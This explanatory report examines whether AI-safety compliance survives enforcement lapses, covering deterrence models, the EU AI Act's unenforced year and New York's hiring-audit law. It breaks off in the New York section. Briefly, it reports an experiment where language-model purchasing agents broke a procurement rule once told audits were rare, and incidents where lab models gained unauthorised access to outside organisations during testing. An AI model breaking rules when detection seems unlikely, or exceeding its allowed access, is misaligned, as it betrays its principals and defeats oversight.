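# Does compliance with AI safety rules survive when monitoring visibly lapses?

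## Deterrence, habit and how a lapse in enforcement can test them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) much as they regulate banks or factories. A legislature writes duties into law, and a public body checks whether companies carry them out and punishes those that do not. The duties fall on developers (called providers in EU law), who build a model or system and place it on the market, and on deployers, who use it on other people, for instance to screen job applicants. Compliance, which means doing what a rule requires, is merely formal when the required document exists and substantive when the document or practice achieves its purpose.

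AI rules often take effect before regulators are ready to enforce them. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, providers of the most advanced models had to comply from 2 August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce those duties began, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The 27 member states police most other AI systems, and they had until the same month to name the authorities responsible. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, counted eight national contact points on the official list in March 2026. By 17 June, nine states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, twelve had partly done so and six had designated neither, according to a public tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. South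 Korea chose to delay enforcement when its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. For at least a year, the responsible ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as loss of life, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration.

Rules can also outlast their enforcers. An agency loses its staff, its budget or its political backing, and the text stays on the books.

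A *lapse* here is a period in which a rule stands but the body meant to enforce it cannot or does not do so. The question is what companies do about their AI safety duties during a lapse they can see, and how fast they change their behaviour when enforcement starts or resumes. If compliance collapses within weeks, a safety law works only about as well as its enforcer's current budget allows. If compliance holds for years, a short period of serious oversight keeps companies compliant long afterwards, and governments can tolerate some gaps in enforcement.

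### The compliance calculation

The economist's standard account of why anyone obeys an inconvenient rule goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. In Becker's account a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which is roughly the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting it. For a regulated company it helps to add a term for trouble that comes from somewhere other than the regulator. The company then complies if

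p × F + R > C

where p is the chance of detection as the company perceives it, F is the penalty, R is the loss that a breach would bring from customers, staff, courts or a damaged reputation, and C is the cost of complying.

The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, F is therefore at most €30 million. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs the company €2 million a year and that it puts the yearly chance of a fine at 10 percent. If the fine would be the maximum, the expected fine is €3 million a year, which is more than the cost of compliance, so the company complies.

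If p falls to zero and R is small, say €200,000, the company stops complying because it saves €2 million and risks a tenth of that. If R is €2.5 million, perhaps because big corporate customers refuse to sign without seeing the safety paperwork, the company carries on as before.

Both companies complied while the regulator was active, so an outside observer could not have told them apart until the lapse. Once the chance of detection is zero, the expected fine is zero, whether the maximum is 3 percent of turnover or 30 percent. But even a small chance of detection would keep the low-R company compliant. At the maximum fine, any perceived chance above 6 percent is enough, since €30 million × 0.06 covers the €1.8 million gap between C and R. Across a whole industry, C and R vary from firm to firm. If firms decide only by this calculation, the share still complying at p = 0 is the share for which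 R exceeds C.

Analyses of this kind of game disagree about whether the reputational loss, R, depends on being caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses nearly the same game for companies that handle personal data in India, but multiplies both the fine and the reputational loss by the probability that a breach occurs and the authorities detect and sanction it. Its worked example has a compliance cost of 10 crore rupees a year (100 million), a fine of 250 crore, a reputational loss of 100 crore and a probability of 15 percent. The expected cost of cheating is then 52.5 crore, and compliance pays at any probability above 2.9 percent. The paper concludes that the fines are already large enough and that the limiting factor is the authority's capacity to detect breaches. At a probability of zero, however, its formula removes the reputational loss along with the fine,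 which implies that every company with a positive compliance cost should stop complying.

Which version is more accurate depends on who discovers the violation. If no regulator is acting, a scandal can't start with a regulator's decision, but it can still start with a whistleblower, a customer's audit or a lawsuit. Most companies presumably face both kinds of risk, so R probably shrinks in a lapse without disappearing.

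There is some evidence for an R of this independent kind. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review of research on pollution, workplace safety and tax, concluded that inspections and sanctions do deter, but that deterrence cannot explain all recorded environmental behaviour. The news site KoreaTechDesk quoted an unnamed Korean industry official as saying that companies fear breaking the AI law as such, whatever the government promises about going slowly on fines. One official's impression is weak evidence, though, and industry has reasons to sound worried. R is also limited because outsiders can only react to a breach they can notice. Anyone can see that a required document is missing from a company's website, but far fewer people can tell when a published document lacks substance. A lapse should therefore reduce substantive compliance before formal compliance, and a count of published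 documents will tend to overstate compliance.

### Only a visible lapse changes the sum

The p in the formula is the likelihood of punishment as a potential offender perceives it. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that the standard model assumes potential offenders know both the likelihood and the severity of punishment before they act. Real companies estimate the likelihood from what they see, such as inspectors' visits, fines in the news or a rival's trouble with regulators.

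If an agency quietly loses half its inspectors, a factory used to a visit every three years may not notice for years. Until it does, it has no new reason to change its behaviour. Companies also sometimes relax too early because they wrongly believe enforcement has stopped. A *visible lapse* is one that the regulated parties know about while it lasts. Only a visible lapse can show what companies do when the chance of being caught falls. If compliance holds up during a hidden lapse, that may show only that companies didn't know about it.

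Enforcement gaps in AI rules are unusually visible. The EU and Korean gaps had published start dates that any compliance lawyer could read. But a company that knows enforcement has lapsed may still expect to be fined later if the regulator can penalize breaches committed during the gap (a look-back penalty). In that case, the probability of punishment, p, never quite reaches zero.

### Drop, decay and recovery

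Three quantities are worth looking for in every case. The *immediate drop* is the compliance lost as soon as the lapse becomes known. The *rate of decay* is how fast compliance keeps falling after that. The *recovery time* is how long compliance takes to return to its earlier level once oversight resumes.

An invented example shows how they fit together. Before a lapse, 80 percent of companies comply. Half of those, 40 percent of the total, have reasons of their own and will comply whatever happens. The lapse begins, there is no immediate drop, and each month the compliance that depends on enforcement shrinks by 10 percent of what is left of it. After t months the compliance rate is

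40 + 40 × 0.9^t percent

which gives 76 percent after one month, 69 after three, 61 after six and 51 after a year. The half-life, the time in which half of the vulnerable compliance disappears, is about seven months.

This industry is on its way to losing half of its compliance, but three months into the lapse it has lost only eleven points, and the rule might still seem to be holding. A finding that compliance "survived" a lapse therefore means little unless the length of the lapse is reported with it. The floor of 40 percent also matters, arguably more than the speed of the decline, because it measures how much compliance never depended on the enforcer.

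Compliance can take longer to recover than it took to decline. A company can stop testing its models in an afternoon, but if it has also let its testers go, it will need months to rebuild the team, however much it fears the returning regulator. If enforcement lapses for twelve months and recovery takes another six, the harm lasts eighteen months.

### What each mechanism predicts

*General deterrence* is compliance by parties who have not been checked or punished themselves but expect that they could be. Regulators can visit only a small part of the companies they oversee in any year, so those that rely on deterrence rely mostly on this kind. Because it works entirely through p, compliance should drop as soon as a lapse becomes public, even at companies that never met an inspector. It should recover just as quickly once the regulator credibly announces that inspections will resume, perhaps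 before the first new one takes place.

*Specific deterrence* is the change in a party's behaviour caused by having itself been checked or punished. A company fined last spring should keep complying for longer during a lapse than one last inspected six years ago, because its memory of enforcement is fresher. Compliance should therefore decline gradually, company by company, as these memories fade. Recovery should also be slow, because inspectors have to visit each company again.

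*Habit persistence* is compliance that continues after the incentive that produced it has gone. Staff know the procedure, the checklist is built into the software, new recruits learn the procedure as standard practice, and nobody reconsiders it. If habit sustains compliance, it should drop only slightly when enforcement lapses and then decline slowly, even where p is zero and R is negligible. Compliance should also last longer where enforcement ran for longer beforehand, because routines take time to form.

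A slow decline in compliance does not by itself prove habit, because at least two other things can produce the same curve. If companies learn about a lapse gradually, compliance will fall gradually even if they all weigh only costs and benefits. Some of the compliance cost C is also paid only once. The operator of a power plant that already has a filter saves only the running costs by switching it off, so may keep it on for purely financial reasons. Researchers can test for habit by looking at what happens when the one-off cost comes round again. A company that complies out of habit should still buy a new filter, even when a purely financial calculation would favor going without. AI developers face such costs often, because each new model needs its own evaluations and paperwork. That gives some reason to expect less inertia in AI than in heavy industry, at least for duties that attach to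 each model separately.

*Crowding out* means that monitoring weakens people's own motive to comply. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experimental game in which a principal could impose a minimum performance before an agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly took it as a sign of distrust. The effect may be weaker than this result suggests. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions with 364 subjects, in which the hidden costs were mostly small and the results largely conflicted with the 2006 ones.

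Fines may do something similar by turning a prohibition into a price. In a classic 2000 study by Gneezy and Rustichini, parents collected their children late from daycare more often after a fine was introduced. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for the same effect in language models. They set up twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and told each one that state regulation requires purchases over $1,000 to go to vendors with a certain environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models picked a certified vendor every time. When the experimenters added that audits were random, that being flagged was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, seven models complied less often than before. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3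 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent.

In the formula, C and F are both $2,400 and p is well below one, so a calculating agent should cheat. But such an agent should also have cheated in the first version, where the prompt mentioned no fine. The extra sentence apparently made the rule look like a matter of costs and benefits. Five models did not change their behavior, and language models are not companies, so the result shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. It is still uncomfortable for a regulator, because compliance was lower when the prompt honestly said enforcement was weak than when it said nothing about enforcement.

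Crowding out could lead compliance to rise or fall when monitoring lapses. If people's own motive to comply revives once the monitor leaves, compliance should hold steady or even rise. If that motive is gone for good, neither it nor the threat of a fine supports compliance, which should fall below its level before monitoring began. Because the hypothesis is compatible with both outcomes, it is hard to refute with a single lapse. Testing it requires a record of what people did before anyone monitored them, which seldom exists.

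### Measuring compliance after the inspectors have gone

No ethics board or parliament would let researchers suspend safety enforcement to measure the effect, so researchers have to wait for a *natural experiment*, a change they did not arrange but that separates affected from unaffected parties well enough to estimate its effect. For example, a budget crisis might close one regional enforcement office and leave another open.

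The usual tool is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose one state suspends factory inspections and its neighbour does not, while a recession squeezes maintenance budgets in both. Over the next year, compliance falls from 80 to 65 percent in the first state and from 80 to 75 percent in the second. The naive estimate of the suspension's effect is the full 15-point fall in the first state. Subtracting the neighbour's 5-point fall reduces the estimate to 10 points.

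That subtraction assumes that the two states would have moved in parallel if inspections had not changed. Researchers can check earlier years, but parallel movement then would only support the assumption, not prove it for the year in question. Lapses also tend to coincide with events that affect the regulated firms in other ways, such as a pandemic, a financial crisis or a change of government. The method is harder to apply to AI because a new AI law tends to cover every company in its market on the same day, leaving almost no unaffected group for comparison.

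The inspectors who deter violations are very often the people who record them, and no statistical method fixes this problem. When inspections stop, recorded violations fall to zero, whatever companies actually do. Companies' own reports are little better, since a company that has stopped complying has a strong incentive to stop reporting or to report that all is well. Researchers can therefore learn from a lapse only if they have evidence from the period that did not depend on the enforcer, such as satellite data, readings from an on-site sensor or a later audit that covers the gap. Such cases are rare, and rarer still for AI safety duties, because so much of what the rules require happens inside the company.

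### Four situations that look alike from outside

"Nobody is enforcing this rule" can describe four different situations, and they do not test the same thing.

When enforcement has not yet begun, as in Korea's grace period or the EU's first year of rules for general-purpose models, companies have no enforced level of compliance to fall from, so researchers cannot measure a drop or a decay. They can measure how many companies comply early, but that number needs careful interpretation, because companies know the date on which p will rise and may simply be getting ready.

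An authority may have enforcement powers but rarely check for violations, so perceived p is low and stays low. The level of compliance under these conditions may reveal a lot about R, but without a change in enforcement, researchers can't measure how long compliance takes to respond to one.

An authority may enforce a rule for years and then suspend enforcement while the rule remains in force. Only a suspension lets researchers observe the full sequence of drop, decay and, if the authority resumes its work, recovery.

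The government may also revoke the rule itself. This is not strictly a lapse in enforcement, since companies that stop complying no longer break any rule. Those that continue do so out of habit or conviction, or because someone other than the state demands it. Revocation is in that sense a harsher test than suspension, because it also removes part of R, the embarrassment of being a lawbreaker. Postponing a duty before it applies has much the same legal effect. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies therefore have no legal duty to follow those rules in 2026.

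In most of the AI cases, enforcement had not begun, enforcement was weak from the start, or a government revoked the rules. Almost all the cases in which working enforcement was suspended and later resumed come from older fields of regulation.

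## The European Union's year of AI rules without enforcement, 2025–2026

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Act bound the developers of new general-purpose AI models, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for policing them, could not punish anyone. The year shows what developers did as the first day of enforcement approached. It can't show compliance decaying, because the EU had not enforced these rules before.

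### The timetable

The duties apply to every general-purpose model that a provider places on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. The AI Office's powers began on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties started, providers have until 2 August 2027 to produce the training-data document discussed below, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Suppose a company released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025. The first model does not need a document until August 2027. The second needed one on launch day, although nobody could fine the company for not having it during the next eleven months. Anyone counting missing documents therefore has to check launch dates first.

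According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent the year helping providers, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how to meet the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), recalls this supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and for access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

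During that year p was therefore zero, unless the Office can still fine companies for breaches committed in it.

### A public form with a date on it

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that providers meet most of their duties under the Act through internal and confidential documents. Outsiders can't count these documents. The main exception is the *training-data summary*, the public account of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires for each model.

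Providers must use the Commission's template, a six-page form in three parts. In the first part they identify themselves and the model, and tick one of three broad size bands for each type of training data, such as text or images. In the second they must list the large public datasets they used, name their crawlers (programs that collect web pages), give the period of collection, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized firms need only list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. In this part they must also disclose whether they trained on their users' data or on text and images that other AI models generated. The third part covers how they respect copyright holders' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

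The provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. Because launches and most summaries are dated, lateness can be measured, at least in principle. No other duty in this part of the Act offers as good a measure of what developers did during the year without enforcement.

The summary is at best a proxy for compliance with safety rules, because it mainly serves copyright holders and others who want to exercise their rights over data. There is also no official register. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, describes assembling a small dataset by hand from corporate PDFs, model repositories and, in one case, the source code of an interactive web page. Nobody outside the companies checks the answers, so if a provider ticks "no" beside user data, readers have to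 trust it.

### Five summaries, then 39, then 80

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz made the first systematic search. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third at the Mozilla Foundation. They used search engines and AI search tools, and manually checked model repositories, legal pages and technical papers. They began with six prominent developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and found nothing.

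By 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues had five documents to assess. Four were summaries of models from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth was a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4. It resembled the template, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a legal disclosure.

The AI Accountability Lab has continued its count since then. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, assessed 39 summaries and estimated that 20 models should have had one but did not. By early December, both figures had roughly doubled in the Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

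| Date | Summaries found | Judged missing | Share found | Leading six with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | no estimate | – | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% | 6 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% | 6 |

The shares are 39 out of 59 and 80 out of 126. The number of summaries doubled under enforcement while the share stayed flat. This can happen when developers release new models, each of which requires a summary, and document about the same proportion of them as before. Between August and December, the Lab's lists grew by 41 models with a summary and 26 without, so 61 percent of the additions had one.

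Some of those additions, though, reflect better searching. In August the researchers complained that they had found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that a second search in July found six summaries beyond the eleven entries already in the dataset. A wider search lengthens both lists, because it finds old summaries as well as old models that nobody had thought to check.

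Summaries for old models also complicate the comparison between August and December. Of the sixteen summaries awaiting a grade in December, nine cover Microsoft Phi models released before August 2025, some as early as 2023. Microsoft didn't owe those until August 2027. They count as found in December, whereas in August the researchers left models with the 2027 deadline off the missing list. Without those nine, the December share is 71 out of 117, or 61 percent.

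The list of models with missing summaries is also unreliable. Fourteen of its 46 models are Google's, and Google tends to publish one document for a whole family of models. The Commission allows this if the summaries would be identical, so Google may believe it has covered some of the fourteen. But the list contains no Chinese models, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began, is on neither list. With the denominator this uncertain, the drop from 66 to 63 percent is not meaningful.

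The last column of the table is more reliable. In January, none of the six leading developers had published a summary that a thorough search could find, but by 7 August all six had.

### The weeks before 2 August

Most of the six published a summary of their training content before enforcement began. In Maynard's first snapshot, from July 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each done so on the template for at least one model, and so had Microsoft. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. xAI then published its first summary in July, for Grok 4.5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, the day the model was released. Mistral's first summaries appeared between Maynard's July search and the Lab's count of 7 August.

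General deterrence theory predicts this response when regulators announce an enforcement date in advance. Developers reacted to the expectation of a fine before any of them had received even a formal demand.

Comparing models from the same company is more informative than comparing different companies, because a company's lawyers, resources and attitude to regulation change much less from one model to the next than they do between companies.

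| Model | Released | Date of summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | none found |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | none found |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | found, date unclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |

OpenAI's case is the clearest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives the dates of the model's EU release and of the summary itself on its first page. The summary came out 231 days after the model reached the EU market and three days before the AI Office could act on a missing summary. OpenAI marked it as version 1, so it was apparently not a revision of an earlier one.

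AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 4.1* lists no summary for Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released three days after the duty began. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists none for its successor either. The Lab also lists Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as missing summaries. From Opus 4.7 onward, every Claude model on the Lab's lists has a summary.

The Opus 4.7 summary was probably late too, since Maynard found nothing from Anthropic on the template three months after that model's launch. However, a single search can miss things, and Anthropic's page was hard to find. The company had enough people to write documentation. On launch day it published a 232-page system card (a report on the model's abilities and risks), which Lee (2026) describes in *What a 232-Page 'AI Report Card' Tells Us*. By comparison, OpenAI's finished form for GPT-5.2 is seven pages long.

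Anthropic may have stopped at Opus 4.7 when it went back to fill the gaps because it regards some of the earlier models as updates of ones already on the market in August 2025, which would give it until 2027. That is conceivable for Opus 4.1 but harder to argue for six models in a row. It may also see little point in documenting models that customers are leaving behind. The six gaps still remained four months into enforcement. OpenAI similarly published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but had none for GPT-5.6 Sol in either August or December. It might not owe one if Sol is a modified Luna, but the Lab's researchers think that models this powerful need their own summaries.

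The approaching start of enforcement changed within weeks what these two companies did with new models. It has done much less to reduce the backlog that built up while nobody could enforce the rules.

### Forms with the answers missing

Publishing a summary is formal compliance. To judge the substance of a summary, Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, which they call metrics. For example, a provider's name and contact details are separate metrics. An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is absent or unusable, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance.

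The checks feed into two overall percentages, each with a letter grade. *Transparency* averages scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. *Usefulness* averages scores for accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to measure whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on the document. The calculation excludes fields that don't apply to a model.

The researchers treat the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who fill them in, so a summary could meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. In the original study, one person scored each document and a second checked the result. Because the grades do not come from two independent readings, a difference between C and C+ means little.

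Such details can't explain the wide gap between the top and the middle of the table. In January, the Swiss summary for the Apertus models scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness, while Phi-4's scored 33 and 25. Of the 64 summaries with grades in December, 46 had a C or C+ for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly minded projects such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss initiative.

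Opus 5 is a typical case from a leading developer. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 100 percent for consistency and 40 percent for completeness. Anthropic named its crawlers properly, but the only dataset it described individually was Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It did not list the services from which it took user data or the models it used to generate synthetic data.

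Common Crawl comes in dated versions, and the AI Accountability Lab found in August that most providers who mentioned it did not say which version they had used. Without that, a publisher can't work out whether its pages were in the training data. Some developers wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves open whether they do. Mistral left out the identifiers of its crawlers, so a site owner reading the summary would not know which ones to block.

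The plainest omission is domain names. The researchers reported in August that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. In that field, OpenAI wrote that its most relevant sources included academic and patent repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. It named no domains, so readers can tell without inside knowledge that it didn't provide what the field asks for.

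The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". Motives are hard to infer from a form, but the pattern fits the expectation that companies will produce the visible document more readily than its substance. Enforcement had done little to change this by December. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has the same grades as its summary for GPT-5.2, but Microsoft's grades have improved, from D and F for Phi-4 to C+ and C for several recent models.

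The AI Office could enforce the rules on training-data summaries more strictly than most others. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission repeated that summaries should include the list of domains, and promised that the Office would check them against the template. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the Office will verify whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the provider used any particular work. A company therefore risks much more by leaving a field blank than by giving a false answer.

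### Buying time, or getting ready?

The most direct assessment of the first months without enforcement was *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, a European digital-policy think tank. They examined what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models, and found a few general sentences in each case. OpenAI's amounted to saying that it had used public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

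Warso and Keller suggested that the companies were "buying time" in a game of chicken, each waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary. The first big developer to publish a detailed disclosure attracts journalists and lawyers, and sets the standard for everyone else. As long as no regulator can act, each company does better by waiting, even if all of them would accept publishing together.

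Open Future offered a second motive. Full summaries might show that all the big developers train on nearly the same data, which is whatever they can reach publicly. That would reveal no trade secret, but it would be awkward for the developers to admit in writing.

In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) similarly presumed, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that companies were exploiting the time between the duty taking effect and its enforcement. They argued that if small teams of researchers could complete the form, rich companies could too.

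Google and OpenAI gave a milder account. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the two companies told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond.

The milder account has some support. The Commission published its template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted the tight timing in the headline of its article, *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after the template, and few legal departments could have finished an unfamiliar disclosure in that time. But GPT-5.2 came 20 weeks after the template, and its summary appeared 33 weeks after that.

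The law's scope was also unsettled for a while. In January 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models fell under the immediate duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. A developer could reasonably have wondered whether a new version of an old model counted as a new model. Maynard argues that the absent companies were mostly relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. That can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for models that were plainly new. Anthropic's Fable 5, which Maynard mentions as absent, was the company's flagship in July 2026.

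The comparison with small teams is also less fair than it looks. Bria trained its model only on licensed images, so the template required little of it, and the Swiss developers used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answer yes to all six categories of source in the form, so they have more to compile and, above all, more to lose. The Law Society of Ireland warns that disclosure may create legal exposure for providers, and a list of scraped domains would help anyone considering a copyright suit. The cost C in the compliance calculation therefore includes the lawsuits that the answers might invite, which probably matter more than the hours spent on the form. For an open-source project whose main appeal is its openness, C is low, and R, the loss from being seen to break the rule, is high. The developers who complied without enforcement were the ones the calculation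 predicts would do so.

The timing of the summaries is the best evidence on the larger companies. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2, Anthropic's for Opus 5 and xAI's first one all date from the last month before enforcement, and Mistral's from about then. Some companies' first summaries appeared before July, but if the companies had only needed time to prepare, the dates should have been scattered over the year as each team finished. The leading developers treated August 2026 as the real deadline, although the law had set it a year earlier. It is hard to tell whether they were still preparing or chose to wait, and perhaps it isn't necessary to, because a compliance team that plans its work around the day fines begin is responding to the fines even if nobody on it decided to break the law.

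### The first formal requests

The AI Office first used its new powers three weeks after receiving them. Reports date this between 24 August and 1 September 2026 because they describe different events. The Office sent requests to AI developers on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time "this week". The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September. Any response should therefore be measured from 24 August.

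More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal requests. Evidently, some companies did not reply to the regulator during the year without enforcement, when replying was optional.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send these questions to some advanced developers because it was already in close contact with them.

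Ignoring a letter is now riskier. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and if that also goes unanswered, it can fine the company solely for not answering. Still, the Office described compliance dialogues as its preferred first tool in a recent FAQ and said they might intensify after August, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company that replied probably had little chance of being fined in the first months.

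The response of Chinese developers is the closest thing to a test of whether the requests themselves had an effect. On 7 August, five days into enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By early December the lab listed four summaries from ByteDance, one from Tencent and one from DeepSeek.

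That is a marked change within four months, in a group that the start date alone had hardly affected. The letters may well have caused it, but the Commission did not name the recipients, and the Lab's list shows when nobody had found a document, not when the company published it. The companies might have filed in mid-August without any letter. The documents are also not especially good. DeepSeek's has a D+ on both measures, and ByteDance's four have a C for transparency and a D or D+ for usefulness.

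Other prominent Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot, appeared on neither of the Lab's lists in December. Their absence doesn't prove a breach. Maynard found no summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, but it was unclear whether Moonshot had placed that model on the EU market.

### Duties that leave no public trace

Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have heavier duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Their compliance during the year without enforcement is largely unknown, because outsiders cannot count missing risk assessments the way the Lab's researchers count missing summaries.

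In July 2026, in the last weeks before enforcement began, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to The Star. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post. However, Euractiv carried a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI reported the incident as promptly as the law requires.

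By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents, which raised the question of whether the Act even applies to models that escape a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The training-data record could make compliance with these hidden duties look better or worse than it was. If companies neglected a duty that any journalist could check, they may have neglected the unseen ones more. But large developers already had their own reasons to test their models and protect them from theft, whereas publishing their data sources exposes them to lawsuits. Anthropic published a 232-page system card but apparently not the seven-page form on its training data, which suggests that these incentives mattered a lot, at least for the leading companies. Their compliance on safety may have been better than their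 record on summaries. The answers to the Commission's questions would help settle this, if the Commission ever publishes them.

### Deployers and the missing national authorities

The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Member states are responsible for checking most of the shops, employers and public bodies that use AI systems, but in June 2026 most states still lacked at least one of the required authorities. That delay matters less because the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed, but some duties for deployers still began on 2 August 2026, including labelling deepfakes and telling people when an AI system is analysing their emotions.

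Gao gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' facial expressions to show them suitable advertisements. The shop must now put up a clear notice. In a country that has not yet appointed an authority to check, this duty, like the developers' duties a year earlier, took effect without enforcement, but with no date set for enforcement to start. Missing shop notices are also much harder to count than documents missing from websites.

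## New York City's AI hiring law under weak enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented case of how deployers treat an AI duty that hardly anyone enforces. It requires employers who screen job applicants with software to publish a document on their own websites, and researchers have been counting those documents since 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has had the power to fine employers since 5 July 2023, but there is no public record of a fine. The chance of punishment started low and stayed low, and after July 2023 employers had no date to prepare for, unlike the EU's developers, who knew when their risk would jump.

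### A yearly audit, a web page and a notice

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates or to assess staff for promotion in the city. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the latest results on their website, and tell candidates that a tool will assess them and which characteristics it measures. Candidates must get this notice ten business days ahead, according to *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on checking the claims of AI agents.

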